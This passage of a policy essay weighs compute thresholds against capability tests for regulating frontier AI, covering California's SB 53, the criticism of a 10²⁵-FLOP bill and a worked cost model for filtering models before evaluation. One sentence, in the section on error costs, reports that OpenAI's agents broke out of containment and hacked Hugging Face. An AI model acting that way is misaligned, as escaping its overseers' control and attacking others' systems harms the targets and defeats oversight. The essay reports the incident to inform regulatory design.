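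Cohere points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the approximation above, Falcon used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, because the model trained with less compute performed better, but it does so much less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

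Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what a threshold is for. A filter that only selects models for testing can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a ban. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that if a rule requires companies to register their models, a company covered by mistake mainly faces some extra paperwork. It accepts that rules restricting how companies release models would need much more careful justification.

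Hooker was right to expect fixed thresholds to become outdated, and the growth of post-training has strengthened her case. But her objections don't show that any other trigger would select models better before training. Cohere's suggestions include thresholds that change over time, additional measures and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler also want thresholds to change and other measures to complement them, so they disagree with Cohere less than the tone of the exchange suggests.

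### The dispute in 2026

California governor Gavin Newsom questioned compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, asking whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses a compute threshold. The federal order of June 2026 instead uses a test of hacking ability.

Much of the argument since then has been about how high the threshold should be. In October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its 10²⁵-FLOP threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had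 called for federal legislation, Sacks said that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right about the direction of the trend. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, as Heim and Koessler report, the computing cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run has fallen from about $7 million in 2024 to a little over $3 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

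A model trained with 10²⁵ operations today is far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, so using 100 times less compute than the frontier doesn't make it harmless. Whether the lower threshold is too low depends on what the law requires of the companies above it. A one-page notice would be a minor burden for a company that had spent $3 million on computing. A $1 million evaluation would add about a third to that cost, compared with about 3% for a 10²⁶ run costing some $32 million.

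Legislators can therefore use both thresholds. Developers could be required to notify the regulator and run cheap automated tests on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and to undergo a full evaluation for those above 10²⁶. This follows Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. It would also answer Sacks's objection while keeping compute as the trigger.

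### A two-stage design

In a two-stage system, an easy-to-apply filter selects models, and evaluations then help decide which safeguards each selected model needs. An example with invented numbers shows why this is usually better than testing every model.

Suppose there are 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, and a full evaluation costs $1 million per model. The evaluation detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table compares testing every model with testing only 30 selected by a filter. A good filter selects nine of the dangerous models, and a poor one selects five.

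| | Test all 1,000 | Good filter | Poor filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of evaluations | $1 billion | $30 million | $30 million |
| Dangerous models tested | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Dangerous models found | 8 | About 7 | 4 |
| Harmless models wrongly flagged | About 50 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Share of flagged models that are dangerous | 14% | 87% | 76% |
| Cost per dangerous model found | $125 million | $4.2 million | $7.5 million |

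With the good filter, the regulator finds nearly as many dangerous models as it would by testing every model, at 3% of the cost. Most flags are also correct, whereas testing every model produces about six false alarms for each dangerous model found, so developers would soon learn to dispute the results.

The poor filter is also cheap, but it excludes half of the dangerous models from testing. Testing the other 970 models would cost $970 million and find four more dangerous ones, at about $240 million each. With the good filter, spending the same amount would find 0.8 more on average, at about $1.2 billion each. The case for filtering therefore depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses, and nobody has measured that for thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP.

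The example also leaves out inconclusive results, which would be easier to deal with for 30 models than for 1,000.

A good filter also can't make up for weak duties. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's compute and revenue thresholds are meant to cover developers like OpenAI, so lowering them wouldn't have helped.

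### What each error costs

The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold has to complete some paperwork and perhaps an evaluation. If the evaluation wrongly flags the model, the developer also has to add safeguards, which can interfere with useful work, as Anthropic's biology filters did for some scientists.

A dangerous model that goes undetected could contribute to a serious attack. If the filter misses the model, the mistake is harder to correct than if an evaluation misses it, because the regulator may not even know that the model exists.

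These costs show when a legislature should lower the threshold. Let *d* be the share of dangerous models among those just below it, *s* the chance that an evaluation detects one, and *H* the expected harm that detection prevents. Let *c* be the cost of an evaluation, *f* the rate of false alarms and *F* the cost of each one. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if:

d × s × H > c + (1 − d) × f × F

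Suppose detecting a dangerous model prevents an average of $500 million in harm and a false alarm costs $2 million. With the other figures from the example, testing more models is worthwhile if at least one in about 360 of them is dangerous. If detection prevents only $100 million in harm, the threshold rises to about one in 73.

With the good filter, one of the 970 models left untested is dangerous, so at $500 million a legislature should keep the threshold where it is. With the poor filter, five are dangerous, or about one in 194, so testing the excluded models would be worthwhile. Those just below the threshold are probably more dangerous than the average excluded model, so it makes sense to lower the threshold gradually and see what the tests find. The shortage of qualified evaluators may limit this expansion before the cost does.

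Strict duties call for a higher threshold because they make each false positive more harmful. For example, SB 27's limit on research computing could seriously hold back a company that posed no special danger. This helps to justify a $1 billion spending test, which would be far too high for a duty to notify.

### Designating models below the threshold

Letting regulators designate individual models is the most important addition to a compute threshold, because it allows them to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This gave developers more certainty but left the state with no quick way to respond to a small dangerous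 model.

Designation works only if somebody finds the model. Testing at random wouldn't be enough. If five of 970 models were dangerous, a random sample of 50 would have only a 23% chance of including any of them. A regulator would do better to look at models with unusually high scores on public benchmarks, models trained on virology or hacking data, and close copies of known dangerous models. Outside researchers could also send warnings, as the EU's scientific panel can.

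The regulator should have to publish its reasons and give the developer a chance to respond. It may also need to act within days, particularly if the developer plans to publish the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, the regulator can still use designation to put duties on the company, but it can't get the copies back.

### Exempting models above the threshold

A developer that can show its model is harmless should be able to avoid the more expensive duties, as the EU allows. This option matters more as capable training runs get cheaper, because many models above a fixed threshold will be ordinary.

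But one reassuring evaluation shouldn't remove a model from oversight. In the example with the good filter, about 20 of the 21 harmless models pass, along with about two of the nine dangerous ones, so roughly one in 12 of the models that pass is dangerous. If passing ended every duty, the regulator would stop receiving information about those two. A successful rebuttal could instead end the duties to repeat full evaluations and to maintain special safeguards, while the developer continued to report incidents and major updates.

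The exemption should also match the evidence. Good results on hacking tests are a reason to relax hacking safeguards, but they show little about virology.

### Precautions that tests can lift

Some safeguards have to start before any test result exists. Heim and Koessler would require a few precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, once a model crosses a compute threshold, and would let the developer drop them if evaluations later showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4, adding safeguards while unsure whether they were needed and leaving open the possibility of removing them.

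A compute trigger works best for measures that are easy to reverse. A company can relax access controls or turn off a filter in a day, but it would have to train the model further to restore knowledge left out of the training data. Legislators should therefore be slower to base hard-to-reverse requirements on compute alone.

Regulators also need to decide what evidence is enough to lift a precaution. If the standard is proof that a model lacks an ability, no developer will meet it. A workable rule could require several kinds of test, a serious attempt by an independent group to elicit the ability, and a review after any major upgrade.

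### Keeping the threshold up to date

Better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a good reason for a regulator to lower a compute threshold. But cheaper computing also brings smaller companies into scope, so the regulator could have good reason to raise it instead.

A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability would soon be far below one that tracks a fixed computing cost. If both started at 10²⁶ and algorithms doubled in efficiency every nine months, the first would fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years. Over the same period, the second would rise to about 2.7 × 10²⁶ at the rate Heim and Koessler report, making it 43 times the first. A legislature has to choose between them, or use a low threshold for light duties and a high one for heavy duties.

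A threshold could also move automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a stable 14 to 16 models a year until 2028, which would keep the regulator's work manageable. But one company's enormous training run could exempt its competitors even though their models had become no safer. Developers also wouldn't know the threshold if the largest run was secret, so the regulator would have to publish a number in advance.

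*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of the frontier. California's annual review may be too slow. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, they improve about 2.5-fold between reviews, and the legislature then has to pass any change. Heim and Koessler suggested checking at least every couple of months whether an update was needed. A regulator allowed to move the threshold within limits set by the legislature could act faster, and developers would still know the range in advance.

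The reviewers must also align their recommendation with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow, so a federal threshold of 10²⁵ could eventually affect California's. The definition may soon matter more, because in November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

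Bommasani and colleagues add that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold. One sign that compute had stopped working as a trigger would be a series of dangerous models well below the threshold. Regulators will notice such a series only if they keep testing some of the models the law doesn't cover.

### When capability should come first

A capability trigger makes sense for a narrow danger with a cheap, reliable test, if the resulting duty can wait until the model exists. Suppose a government wants to give hospitals and power companies a few weeks to fix software flaws before the public gets a powerful hacking model. It doesn't need to know about the model before training, and it can ignore large models that are bad at hacking. The federal order's choice of a hacking benchmark suits that purpose, although its secrecy and voluntary status cause other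 problems.

Capability should also be the first trigger for modified versions of open models. The original training run may have crossed the compute threshold long ago, and a company may spend only a few thousand dollars modifying the model. A short test of the skill the company trained would be a better guide to the danger than measuring compute again. To spare hobbyists, the rule could apply only to people who train a model on sensitive subjects such as virology or software exploits.

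In both cases, someone other than the developer should choose the test questions and be able to rerun the test. The test should also be hard to fail by accident. Hacking tasks come closer to meeting these conditions than biology tests do, because a computer can check whether an exploit works in minutes, while finding out whether a novice can put a model's advice into practice takes weeks of laboratory work.
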